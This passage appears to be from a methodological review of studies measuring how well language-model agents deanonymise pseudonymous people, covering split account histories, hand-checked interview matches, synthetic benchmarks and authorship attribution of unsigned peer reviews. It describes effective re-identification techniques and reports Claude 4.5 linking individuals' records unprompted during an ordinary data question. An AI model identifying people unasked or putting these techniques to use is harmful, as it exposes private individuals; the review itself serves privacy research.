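The effect was probably small, because the agent had neither the username nor the exact wording of any post to search for. But Lermen and colleagues do not report blocking Hacker News pages or checking how often the agent opened one. Wen and Li, who found their subjects on a Reddit forum, removed every search result from that forum before a model could see it. Anyone repeating the Hacker News test could filter out Hacker News results in the same way and log the pages the agent reads.

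The models may also have learned the link during training, which would affect both experiments and again raise recall. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. Even without those profiles, the models could have memorised the link, because the LinkedIn address in a bio often contains the person's name.

They also argue that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the models did better with more reasoning effort. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since reasoning can help a model recall what it has learned. When Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to attribute Reddit comments without tools, its accuracy on accounts it had rated a little familiar rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort. A cleaner test would use people who added their LinkedIn address after the models' training data ended.

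#### Users with no secret to keep

Even without these biases, the people in the test would differ from most pseudonymous users because they had already made their identities public. Connecting such an account to its owner does little harm, so recall among these users overstates how many people could be harmed by being identified. It is also weak evidence about users who actively protect themselves, for example by changing details about their lives.

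To test how much false details protect users, Wen and Li replaced true facts about the subject with plausible false ones in the same 143 interviews. The average success rate fell from 75% to 34%. No model identified the subject in 44 of the interviews. In the others, some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. A pseudonymous user who invents a different city or employer can therefore expect some protection, but can't rely on it.

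To study people who do have a secret, a tester could find users who revealed their identity after years of posting under a pseudonym, and use only their posts from before that. Volunteers could also disclose their identity to the tester in confidence. Both groups are still self-selected, but they wrote their posts when they wanted to stay hidden. The ICML peer reviews that Desai and colleagues studied share this advantage, because the reviewers expected the authors not to learn their names.

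### What the linked users imply about everyone else

The experiment measured recall only for the 995 linked accounts, which make up 1.1% of the 89,000 Hacker News accounts in the pool. If the system can match 54% of them to a LinkedIn profile, that is 0.6% of all accounts. The share of the whole pool that it could match is therefore between 0.6%, if it could match none of the other accounts, and 99.5%, if it could match all of them.

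In general, if *s* is the share of accounts that are linked, *m* the share of those that the system can match, and *u* the unknown share that it can match among the rest, then

share of all accounts matched = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *u*.

Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the range is always 1 − *s* wide, or about 99 percentage points here. Improving the system hardly helps, because even if it matched every linked user, the range would only move to between 1.1% and 100%.

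Economists call such limits worst-case bounds. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used them early in the pandemic, when only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested. Most of those people had symptoms or had been near an infected person, so they were not typical of the population. Without any assumption about untested people, the infection rate could lie anywhere in a range more than 99 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was easy to defend given who was getting tested. This assumption lowered the upper limit to about 52%.

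The equivalent assumption on Hacker News is that unlinked users are no easier to match than linked users. Under this assumption, *u* is at most 54%, so the system could match between 0.6% and 54% of all accounts. Knowing how many users have a LinkedIn profile would narrow the range further. For example, if 40% of the unlinked users had none, the upper limit would drop to about 33%.

This assumption is reasonable for people who are trying to stay pseudonymous, but it may fail for the pool as a whole. People who don't link to LinkedIn can still use their full name as their username or link to a personal website. Without redaction, they are easier to identify than anyone in the test. A tester should set these openly identified accounts aside before working out the range for the rest.

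Raising the lower limit requires evidence about unlinked users. Suppose a tester draws 200 unlinked accounts at random and asks their owners to reveal their identities in confidence. If 100 agree and the system matches 30 of them, it can match between 30 and 130 of the 200, because its success on the other 100 is unknown. This gives a range of 15–65% for unlinked users and almost the same range for the whole pool, before allowing for sampling error. The range is still wide, but it is half as wide as before and requires no assumption about the people who refused.

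### The case for the tests

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that selecting users who linked their own accounts may inflate recall. They respond that nobody can verify a match for a user who has not revealed their identity, and that they did not run the agent on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts for ethical reasons. Confidential volunteers would partly solve both problems, but recruiting them would take much longer than collecting public links.

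They also argue that the rate of false matches should carry over to other users even if recall does not, but this claim needs separate evidence. Finally, they argue that the methods worked in many settings, including tests on split profiles, which do not depend on users linking their accounts. This is good evidence that the ability is real, but much weaker evidence for any particular recall figure, since all three groups in the agent experiment had disclosed their identity and recall still varied from 25% to 67%.

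In a conference abstract, Lermen and colleagues describe their ground truth as "naturally-occurring cross-platform links". The links are natural in that nobody created them for the experiment, but users chose whether to add one, so the sample was self-selected.

The selection of users matters less when comparing methods. Every method in the matching experiment was tested on the same 987 profiles and the same pool, so unusually open users made the task easier for all of them. Comparing candidates with a language model worked much better than simply taking the most similar summary. That advantage is therefore more likely to hold for other users than the 54% figure, although its size may change.

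### Reasons recall could be higher

In other ways, the tests were harder than a real investigation. The redaction removed cues that an investigator would have, including usernames, which people often reuse across sites. In the email-based sample, Goga and colleagues found matching or similar usernames for 38% of people with both Twitter and Facebook profiles, and for 71% of those with both Facebook and LinkedIn profiles. People who want to stay hidden presumably reuse usernames less, but some will still do so.

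The redaction may also have been too strict in places. A pseudonymous user might name an unusual project they founded without realising the name leads to them. The model replaced such names with general descriptions, so the tests did not count this kind of exposure. The model's summaries would also have lost other clues, such as a turn of phrase or an offhand remark.

The scoring could also have made the matching system look slightly worse than it was. Lermen and colleagues accepted any account they knew belonged to the right person, and found four additional accounts by hand. If they missed others, they may have marked the system wrong for finding a person's second account.

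Recall would probably be higher now, mainly because models have improved. The matching system used GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Wen and Li later gave several models web search and the same 143 interviews, without any masking. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the subjects, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison somewhat exaggerates general progress, because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even for its time.

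Models have kept improving since then at the related task of naming the Reddit account behind a single comment. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 got 17% right and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, got 31%. Those models had no web access and had to produce a username, so the figures cannot be used to update the Hacker News results. But the improvement makes it likely that a current model would identify more of the same 338 users than the agent did in February.

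The February figures are probably still too high for pseudonymous users who reveal little, but they may already be too low for those who write as openly as the linked users did.

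## Other sources of known answers: split histories, hand-checked matches and invented people

Users who have publicly linked two accounts supply the right answers themselves, but they are unusually open. The three main alternatives are to split one person's posts into two artificial accounts, to judge by hand whether a name proposed by a model fits the text, and to generate texts and records about invented people. Each distorts the results differently.

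### Splitting one account in two

A tester can split quietlathe's posts into two sets and give each its own username. The tester then knows that the same woman wrote both, without having to learn her name. This works with any active account, so it can yield thousands of known answers. However, a model that succeeds has only linked two accounts and hasn't named anyone.

The practice is older than today's language models. In *Are 140 Characters Enough?*, Almishari, Kaafar and colleagues (2014) randomly split the tweets of each of 8,262 very active Twitter users. They tried to match 100 tweets from each user to the rest of that user's tweets by counting pairs of letters. This crude method identified the right user 95% of the time, and 87% of the time among 10,000 users who tweeted less. *User Identity Linkage in Social Media Using Linguistic and Social Interaction Features* (2023) describes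 two versions of the split, one random and one that assigns tweets alternately to each half in date order. Either way, posts about the same events end up in both halves. For example, if someone tweets twice during a football match, one tweet may well fall in each half.

Lermen and colleagues split Reddit histories in ways that avoid some of this overlap. Their film-forum test used 9,781 people who posted in 2024 in both Reddit's largest film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. Each user's posts in the large forum became the query, and their posts in the smaller forums became the candidate. A language model reduced each half to a list of films with estimated ratings and dates, and the matching system received only these lists. At 90% precision, the system had a recall of 8.5%.

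Recall depended heavily on how many films a user had discussed in both halves.

| Films in both halves | Users | Share of users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 11.4% | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 2.5% | 48.1% |

Users with at least five films in common make up 14% of the sample but account for 45% of the correct matches. The overall figure of 8.5% would therefore change a good deal in a forum with fewer enthusiasts.

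### Adjusting for quieter users

The table contains what a tester needs to estimate that change. Overall recall is the average of the four groups' recall, weighted by each group's share of users:

0.483 × 3.1% + 0.378 × 8.4% + 0.114 × 23.2% + 0.025 × 48.1% = 8.5%.

The tester can estimate recall for users who post less by keeping the four recall figures and changing the share of users in each group. If 80% of users in another forum had one film in common, 16% had two to four, 3.5% had five to nine and 0.5% had ten or more, recall would be about 4.9%.

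Even this figure is too high for a whole forum, because Lermen and colleagues left out everyone whose two halves had no film in common. A system that uses only films cannot match these people. If there were as many of them as there were users in the test, recall would halve, to about 4% for the original mix and 2.4% for the quieter one.

Reweighting changes precision too. The correct matches in the four groups add up to the overall figure at both 90% and 99% precision, which suggests that Lermen and colleagues applied the same required score to everyone. If so, the 90% precision holds for the original mix of users but not necessarily within each group. A larger share of the proposed matches may be wrong among people with only one film in common, so precision could be well below 90% on a forum full of them. Calculating it would require the number of wrong matches in each group, which the paper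 doesn't give.

To apply the results to a real population, the tester should group the test users from the start by a measure visible on a single account, such as its number of posts. The number of films that two accounts have in common is unsuitable because nobody can count them without first knowing that the accounts belong to the same person.

Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the test. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit histories by date, they used only people with at least 200 comments over at least three years, and at least 100 comments in each half, so their test provides no information about someone who has written 30 comments. People who post this little can easily be the majority. In the Twitter data that Almishari and colleagues used, 73% of users had posted ten tweets or fewer in about six months. The two groups of users they studied came from the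 most active 1.4%, and the activity levels they covered applied to only about 0.5% of all users. A tester should therefore state what share of the target population the test covers and treat recall for the rest as unknown.

### Splitting an account by date

The split by date is the largest of these tests and probably the source of the widely quoted 68%. Lermen and colleagues divided each user's comment history at the date that left as many comments as possible in the smaller part, then discarded a year of comments around that date. The earlier parts of 5,000 users' histories became the queries. The candidates were the later parts of the same users' histories, plus those of 5,000 other users. They tuned the system on one set of users and reported results on another, which guards against a method that works only on the accounts used to tune it.

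A model first removed uninformative comments and summarised the rest as a list of lasting traits, such as the user's city, job and hobbies. For about 80% of queries, the right candidate was among the 15 with the most similar summaries. Choosing the most similar one gave 38.3% recall at 90% precision, and letting a model choose among the 15 raised recall to 47.8%. Finally, another model compared the proposed matches in pairs and ranked them by how convincing they were, which raised recall to 67.3%.

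That last step works only with a large batch of queries, because it compares each match with the others. The 67.3% figure therefore applies to someone who links accounts in bulk. For a stalker with one target, 47.8% is probably closer, although using a stronger model's own confidence scores might improve on that. Such scores worked better than the ranking in the film test.

### Why two halves are easier to match than two accounts

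A one-year gap removes shared news and short-lived circumstances, but most of a person's life stays the same. Before and after the gap, quietlathe lives in Melbourne, calibrates hearing aids and posts in the same woodturning forum. She had no reason to hide the link between the halves, because she wrote them as one account. If she opened a throwaway account to ask about a divorce, she would probably leave out the lathe, the city and the job. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that split profiles are "inherently alike" and that a person's main and alternative accounts may differ more.

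Real throwaways are also much smaller. In research described by the University of Michigan School of Information, self-declared throwaway accounts on Reddit lasted 39 days on average. Some belonged to people who already had a regular profile but did not want a particular question attached to it. An account that short-lived could not have been included in a test that required three years of activity.

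Older research on writing style suggests that authors are harder to identify across different kinds of site. In *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) found that leading methods identified the right author 83.5% of the time when the known and unknown texts came from the same kind of site, but only 34.3% of the time when they came from different kinds, such as a blog and a Twitter feed. Methods adapted to the change reached up to 70%. The people in their main dataset had publicly linked their blog and Twitter account, so accuracy fell even without anyone trying to hide their identity.

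Two accounts can be linked, however, even when their owner writes about different subjects on each. Almishari and colleagues searched the web for people who had written about running several Twitter accounts and found 14. Most had a general personal account and another on a particular topic, such as politics or sport. Given more than 20 tweets from one account, the letter-pair method always found the other, even among the accounts of more than 8,000 other users. A perfect result on 14 people is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and these people had publicly disclosed both accounts.

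Lermen and colleagues compare splitting a user's history by date to linking an abandoned account to its owner's new one. The comparison is fair for someone who starts again under a new name and keeps the same habits, but poor for a throwaway account.

A tester can make split profiles progressively harder to match, for example by ensuring that no forum appears in both halves, or by cutting the query to a few dozen comments from a single month. Recall at each stage would show how quickly the method fails as the halves become more like a main account and a throwaway. Even the hardest version would not include deliberate concealment, because each user wrote all their posts under one name.

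### Checking a model's matches by hand

Texts from people who have not revealed their identity avoid this artificiality, but somebody has to judge whether the model has identified them correctly. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals about their use of AI. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. They had consented to publication, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Anthropic later told Li that this redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

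Li was the first to report tracing participants. From the 125 interviews with scientists, a model picked out 24 that appeared to mention published work, and an agent searched the web for each publication. The agent rated its confidence "very high" in seven cases. Li read those interviews alongside the publications and accepted six of the matches. In the seventh, the project seemed to be still under review, although the agent had found earlier papers by largely the same team.

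These six matches link interviews to publications, and only some of them identify the interviewee. A match to a doctoral thesis does, because a thesis has one author, but a paper with six authors leaves six possible interviewees unless the transcript reveals which part of the work the speaker did.

Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It proposed names for 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers read the transcripts, found that two contradicted the proposed person's academic profile, and counted the other nine as correct. They judge that their agent found 50% more matches than Li's, but add that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either experiment.

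Ko and colleagues confirmed the identities of six scientists. They accepted a match only if several cues in the transcript fit the proposed person and public evidence supported it. They cannot tell whether these are the same six cases as Li's, because neither study reveals any identities.

Wen and Li covered all 1,250 interviews and checked matches by repeating runs instead of relying on a single judgement. Their first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of these pointed to Anthropic's dataset itself, which the agent had found online, and three to a business or organisation. The other 61 named a person. When the researchers reran those 60 dataset cases, 11 more produced a name. They then ran each of these interviews up to four times. They counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, at least twice with high confidence.

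Thirty of the 72 interviews with a confident name failed the repeat test, which is a good reason to distrust hand-checked results from a single run. The other 42 passed, and one more, found by a method that never openly asked for an identity, brought the total to 43.

| Study | Interviews tried | What counted as a match | Matches | Share of those tried | Share of all 125 scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
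| Li | 24 that mentioned published work | Publication fitted on close reading | 6 | 25% | 4.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 that discussed past research | Transcript did not contradict the person's profile | 9 | 27% | 7.2% |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists; number tried not stated | Several cues and public evidence agreed | 6 | Not stated | 4.8% |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250, mostly non-scientists | Same person in three of four runs | 43 | 3.4% | Not stated |

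Most of the difference between 25% and 3.4% comes from the denominators. Li's 25% covers only scientists who discussed something findable, and it falls to 4.8% when the other 101 interviews count as failures. Likewise, the 27% and 7% from Lermen and colleagues describe the same nine people with different denominators. The 3.4% is lower mainly because 80% of the interviews came from the general workforce. Wen and Li found a higher rate among scientists, whose projects lead to public papers.

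The checking rules also affect the results. Without the check against the transcripts, Lermen and colleagues would have reported 11 of 33, or 33%. The samples are also too small to show whether the first two studies' results differ. The 95% confidence intervals are about 12–45% for Li and 15–44% for Lermen and colleagues, and they don't account for any mistakes in the checking.

Those mistakes are the main weakness of the method. Suppose an agent names a marine biologist because the transcript describes an unusual way of tagging squid. The checker confirms that the biologist tags squid that way and accepts the name, even though everyone else in the same laboratory tags them that way too. The checker has used the same clue as the agent, so their agreement adds little. Repeating the run removes random errors but not systematic ones. A model that always favours the best-known person in a small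 field will pass the test every time.

A checker also cannot count the misses. When the agent names nobody, the checker cannot tell whether the agent searched badly or the participant was impossible to identify. Hand-checking therefore gives a count of convincing matches, but it cannot be used to calculate recall.

A tester can make the check more independent by giving the agent only half of each interview and comparing the person it names with details in the other half. The checker could also judge that person alongside several colleagues from the same field, without knowing which one the agent chose. If Anthropic has kept a record of who took part, it could confirm how many of the researchers' names are right without saying which.

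Ko and colleagues had an outside check of this kind in a small test on ChatGPT conversations. The logs came from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. Their agent read 30 conversations with the direct identifiers masked and named one person, who was a member of the group. A random guess would almost never name someone in so small a group, but clues about the group's employer and research topic could have led the agent to the wrong member.

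### Interviews invented around real people

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx because the real interviews didn't come with the speakers' identities. They began with people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves. A model listed facts about each person from those pages. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote a fictional interview in which a speaker who fits those facts answers eight questions about using AI at work. The questions were based on those in ten of Anthropic's real interviews.

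Two other models flagged interviews that gave the wrong occupation, contradicted the facts or exposed a direct identifier, and people reviewed every flagged case. For example, the reviewers removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it but could keep it if the speaker only worked there. The researchers also removed all personal names before the test.

To check whether the synthetic interviews were realistic, the researchers mixed 50 of them with 50 real ones and asked 30 people to label ten each as real or synthetic. The judges were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. They labelled 70% of the synthetic interviews and 69% of the real ones as real.

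The interviews sound human, but they may reveal more than a real conversation would. GPT-5.4-mini had instructions to include as many of the listed facts as it could without disrupting the flow of the conversation. About 31% of those facts appeared openly in the interviews, and another 22% appeared indirectly. Nobody can make the same count for Anthropic's interviews without knowing who the interviewees were.

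Wen and Li tested 15 configurations of model, reasoning setting and web search (on or off). The best five named the right person in 47.0–48.3% of the 822 interviews. Confidence ratings were also reliable in six configurations with web search, where 89–97% of the names rated high or very high confidence were right.

Occupation made a large difference. Counting only confident answers, the configurations identified an average of 51% of professors but 6% of actors. A professor's employer, field and publications are all on the web and together match only one person, while each film credits dozens of actors. Journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors and actors make up 57% of the subjects, so the overall figure depends on this mix. A tester could reweight it by occupation, as with the film results.

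Known answers also let Wen and Li see where an agent failed. Once the right name had appeared in a search result, the agents gave it 91% of the time, but even the best configuration found the name in only 53% of the interviews. When they instructed models to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on a sample of 143 interviews fell from 96.5% to zero, yet the right name still appeared in its search results for 62% of them. A tester who saw only the final answers might have concluded that the model could not find these people.

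#### Are the interviews too easy to trace?

The construction is somewhat circular, because a model puts facts from a web page into an interview and an agent then succeeds by finding a web page that contains those facts. Suppose quietlathe's website mentions a second prize for a set of nesting bowls. In the synthetic interview, she brings up the bowls and the prize, and a search for them leads back to her site. In a real interview about AI at work, she might talk mostly about a difficult patient last Tuesday, something no web page mentions.

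Wen and Li kept the original Reddit posts out of the search results but do not report removing the linked pages that supplied the facts. Removing those pages too and rerunning the test would be a simple check. If the agents still found most people through other pages, the circularity would matter much less.

The best agents identified 48% of the synthetic subjects, while the same researchers confirmed matches for 3.4% of Anthropic's participants. This gap overstates the effect of using synthetic interviews, because the real ones were given to a different model under a stricter rule. Many of the real participants also probably have little about them online, whereas every AgentDoxx subject has at least one public page.

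A fairer comparison is between the professors in AgentDoxx and the 33 scientists that Lermen and colleagues selected for having discussed past research. Their identification rates are 51% and 27%. Newer models may explain some of that gap, but the 51% average includes several weak configurations, some without web search. The synthetic interviews are therefore probably easier to trace than real ones, perhaps by a factor of two for academics, though this is a rough estimate from small and dissimilar groups.

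To measure directly how much model-written interviews inflate recall, researchers would need volunteers with public web pages. Each volunteer would give a real interview, and a model would write a second one from the facts on their page. The same agent would then try to identify the volunteer from each interview, and researchers would compare recall on the two sets.

None of this affects comparisons between models or defences on the same interviews, which Wen and Li designed AgentDoxx to make. They warn against reading its figures as estimates of the risk to the general population.

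### Invented records

In InferLink, a benchmark by Ko and colleagues, the people are fictional too. Each case has two tables of ten records, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five attributes, two of which are rare enough to identify that person. In one case, the first table lists a shop's customers and the second lists anonymous product reviewers.

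The researchers gave models the same tables with three requests. The first was an ordinary business question, such as whether people who write reviews spend more. The second was to find any customer who was also in the anonymous table, and the third was to look for a customer identified by name. They used each request with 20 pairs of tables for each of three types of clue, which made 180 cases.

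| Request | GPT-5 linked the person | Claude 4.5 linked the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business question | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 85% | 92% |
| Find a named customer | 85% | 98% |

The first row matters most because nobody had asked the models to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 usually did so anyway while answering the business question. GPT-5 seldom did, although the second row shows it could. The scores therefore reflect a model's tendency to identify people as well as its ability to do so. When Ko and colleagues added an instruction not to link records, both models' rates fell to 7% or less for all three requests.

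Because the people in InferLink are invented, no model can have memorised their identities or found them on the web. But the matching task is very easy. A random guess among ten records is right 10% of the time, and the designers made sure that the clues pointed to one person. Ko and colleagues call the benchmark intentionally simplified and leave cases with near-identical people to later work. InferLink is good evidence that models link records unprompted, but its percentages don't measure how often they would succeed among thousands of real accounts.

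### Could the models have known the Netflix data?

Ko and colleagues reran the Netflix experiment using real records and artificial clues. They shifted about half of the known ratings by one star and moved each date by up to 21 days. Given two such ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the 2008 method.

That comparison makes GPT-5 look slightly better than it should, because the older method's 56.0% comes from a version that accepted dates up to 14 days apart, and about a third of the altered dates were off by more than that. A version that allowed 21 days reached 60.2%. Claude 4.5's results varied so much between the three samples of users that its ranking against the older method is uncertain.

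Contamination is a greater worry, because researchers have discussed the Netflix ratings for two decades and Ko and colleagues do not report checking whether the models had memorised them. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) raises the same concern about MovieLens-1M, another public set of film ratings that researchers often use for testing. According to figures in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026), GPT-4 had memorised 81% of that dataset and LLaMA-3.1 405B 13%.

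However, a model that can recall a dataset's films may not be able to recall its users' histories. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) gave three open-weight models all but the last item in a MovieLens user's history and asked for the missing one. The models got it right at most 0.22% of the time. They are weaker than GPT-5, so this doesn't settle whether GPT-5 could recall users' histories in the Netflix test.

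Memorised ratings would also have been of little use there, because the model already had the full records of all 1,000 people, including the one it was looking for. The answer was an anonymous record number, so knowing who the subscribers were would not have helped either.

The 2008 method is well documented, and knowing it could have helped the models more. They could write and run code, so they could have rebuilt it. That would not undermine Ko and colleagues' conclusion that a model can now do this work without a specialist, but it would make the result weaker evidence that models can invent such methods.

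A tester could prevent a model from relying on memorised ratings by giving every film a new number and shifting all the dates by the same number of days. The matching task would stay the same, but any records the model had memorised would no longer match the data.

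## Separating inference from memory and from web lookup

Memory is a bigger problem in tests on real people's writing than in the Netflix test. A model that names the owner of the quietlathe account is marked correct whether it remembered who the owner was, found the name by searching the web or inferred it.

How a model identified a user determines who else is at risk and what they can do about it. People exposed by a page that links their pseudonym to their real name can take it down, which may stop future lookups but won't affect a model that has already learned the link. This doesn't help those exposed by inference, because the model didn't need a page that states the link.

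Five checks help to separate these explanations.

| Check | What it rules out or measures | What could still explain a correct name |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off web access | Rules out lookup | A remembered link, a remembered author or inference |
| Keep the web, but block pages that contain the answer | Rules out lookup on those pages | Copies elsewhere, memory or inference |
| Use text newer than the model | Rules out a remembered copy of the text with its author's name | A remembered author or inference |
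| Use text that nobody has published | Rules out a remembered or findable copy, whatever the model's age | A remembered author or inference |
| Supply the topic alone | Measures how often the model can guess the name from the subject | Not applicable |

### Switching off the web, or blocking parts of it

Ko and colleagues ran their Netflix and invented-record tests without web retrieval, so lookup cannot explain any of those results. But disabling the web also prevents searches that inference may require. In the AOL test, their agent started with only a search history. It inferred the person's likely job, location and interests, then searched professional directories and institutional pages for someone who matched. Without the web, it could have named only people in its training data.

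A low score without web access doesn't show that an investigator with a browser would fail. The gap between a model's scores with and without the web doesn't measure lookup alone, because some of the extra answers come from inference that used a search.

To separate inference from web lookup, a tester can leave the search tool on and block the pages that reveal the answer. The tester also has to remove those pages from the search results, because their previews can show both the username and the real name. Archived copies and pages about the dataset itself need blocking too. The AOL logs have been public for 20 years and reports have identified a few of the users, so anyone repeating that test should block pages about the logs.

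A tester can block only the pages they know about, so it helps to save everything the search tool returns and check afterwards for pages that mention both the account and the person.

Some cases fall between lookup and inference. In several of Ko and colleagues' AOL cases, a user had searched for a particular business's web domain or licence, and a public registry had a matching entry. A registry can show who owns a domain, but the agent still had to infer that the owner had typed the searches. In one of the interviews with scientists, the agent found a public profile that described the person's research philosophy in nearly the same words. No page linked the interview to the scientist, so the agent inferred the match, but this kind of inference mainly threatens people who reuse their own phrases. A tester should count such cases separately.

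### Using new or unpublished text

A model without web access can still recall a text from its training data, along with the author's name. Testers can prevent this by using text newer than anything the model was trained on. The "knowledge cutoff" that developers usually give for a model may be too early a date for this, because it generally applies only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and later stages may use more recent text.

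Desai and colleagues therefore treat only text published after a model's release as completely safe. They collected peer reviews, research papers, stories and Reddit comments that appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so that model cannot have been trained on any of them.

The protection is slightly weaker for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored highest. Its knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the texts, so a later training stage could in principle have included some of them.

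Memory is unlikely to explain much, because Opus 5.5 also identified many of the writers and Fable 5.2 did better than Opus 5.5 on unpublished reviews too. However, Fable 5.2's lead is much larger on Reddit comments (31% against 17%) than on the ICML reviews (55.5% against 48.8%), and knowing more about Reddit users could explain that as well as better inference could. Running Fable 5.2 on comments posted after its release would settle the question.

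New text can also repeat old text. A novelist may publish an extract from a chapter she posted two years earlier, and a Reddit user may tell the same story every few months.

Unpublished text largely avoids this problem. For the ICML reviews, the model providers received only the text of each review, without the reviewer's name. Researchers whose papers were reviewed had also seen the reviews, so a few may have reached the web. But those researchers didn't know who had written the reviews, so a model that had read such a copy would still not have learned the reviewer's name.

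Testers also have to keep their own material out of future training data, since a provider could train its next model on the text they send. Desai and colleagues used paid services whose terms exclude training on customers' inputs. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, they chose hosts that retain no data.

### Naming the writer from one text

In each test, the model received a single text, with no tools, no list of candidates and no writing samples. The researchers had removed bylines, author biographies, acknowledgements and other direct clues, but kept in-text citations.

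| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews, never public | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| Newly posted journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |
| The same, without those labelled AI-written | 789 | 39.3% | 28.4% |
| Newly posted papers on language technology | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Newly posted stories and novel extracts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
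| Newly posted Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |

The ICML result is the strongest evidence so far that a model can identify the writer of an unsigned text without having seen the answer. It also shows that a model can recognise someone across different kinds of writing. These reviewers have presumably published mostly research papers under their own names, so Fable 5.2 must have matched unsigned reviews to people whose writing it had seen mainly in other forms.

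The journal reviews have two very different scores because Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, labelled 770 of them as AI-written, and the models named the reviewer of only 1–4% of those. The 39% figure applies to people who write their own reviews, and the 21% figure to the reviews that journals now publish. Fable 5.2 did much better on reviews from the Nature family of journals, where it named 78% of the reviewers. Many reviewers for these journals are prominent experts.

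The score for papers is not directly comparable because the model only had to name one author, so a paper with six authors had six correct answers.

Among the stories, Fable 5.2 named well-known authors far more often than lesser-known ones. It named the author of 4% of the 71 stories by people with no profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site, and of all 34 stories by people whose books had at least 10,000 ratings there.

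The model also did better on longer stories. It identified the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Similarly, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of the volunteers' ordinary reviews but only 31% of their meta-reviews, which are much shorter. Only two of the six volunteers wrote meta-reviews, though, so length may not explain the whole gap.

### How much the subject gives away

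In the topic test on 34 new papers, Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 12% of the papers when given keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. In all three versions, the model had to name one junior and one senior researcher. When only the senior name counted, the figures were 9%, 41% and 65%.

An abstract is therefore often enough to identify an author, but a broad topic usually is not. How much the full text adds to the abstract is uncertain because there were so few papers. The 95% confidence intervals are about 37–69% for the abstract and 60–88% for the full text. They overlap, but both conditions used the same papers, which makes the comparison more reliable than the intervals suggest.

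The subject helps much less with reviews. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the reviewer for 28% of the 789 journal reviews not labelled as AI-written when it was given the review, but for 2% when it was given just the title and abstract of the reviewed paper. Many people could have reviewed a given paper, so most of the identifying information must be in what the reviewer wrote.

This control used journals from fields outside AI. Knowing the subject might help more at a machine-learning conference. A tester could check this by giving a model only the titles and abstracts of the papers submitted to ICML.

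#### Citations of the reviewer's own work

Self-citation is a strong cue. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 80% of the journal reviews that contained a self-citation and 17% of those that didn't. But only 106 reviews contained one, and they accounted for about a quarter of the model's correct answers. Among the newly posted papers, the figures were 72% with self-citations and 42% without.

Part of the difference may come from who the reviewers are, since those with relevant work of their own to cite are probably better known than those without. A tester could check this by masking the self-citations in those 106 reviews and running them again. Desai and colleagues give the comparison only for journal reviews and papers, so we don't know how much self-citation contributed to the 55.5% on ICML reviews.

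#### Rewriting the text

Desai and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on texts whose style another model had disguised. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to make the style less identifiable and keep the meaning.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
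| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting papers hardly protected their authors, which suggests the model identified them mainly by content. Rewriting private reviews cut accuracy by more than half, so wording seems to matter much more there.

However, the fall in accuracy reflects more than the loss of style. A rewrite can also lose small factual clues, and it makes the text look AI-written, which may discourage a model from naming a human author. A useful control would be a second rewrite that preserves the author's style. If accuracy fell just as far, the loss of style could not be the main reason for the first fall.

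The models' explanations usually mention both content and style. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the author of one signed review in a Nature journal, citing an argument that few specialists make, the reviewer's description of their field, British spelling and slightly non-native syntax.

In a sample of 5,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often when its explanation mentioned the review's format. This fits the other evidence that content matters, but a model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

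### A remembered author

Testing a model on new or unpublished text rules out a memorised answer, but the model may still recognise the author from other writing it saw in training. For example, a model trained on hundreds of posts by quietlathe may recognise a new one.

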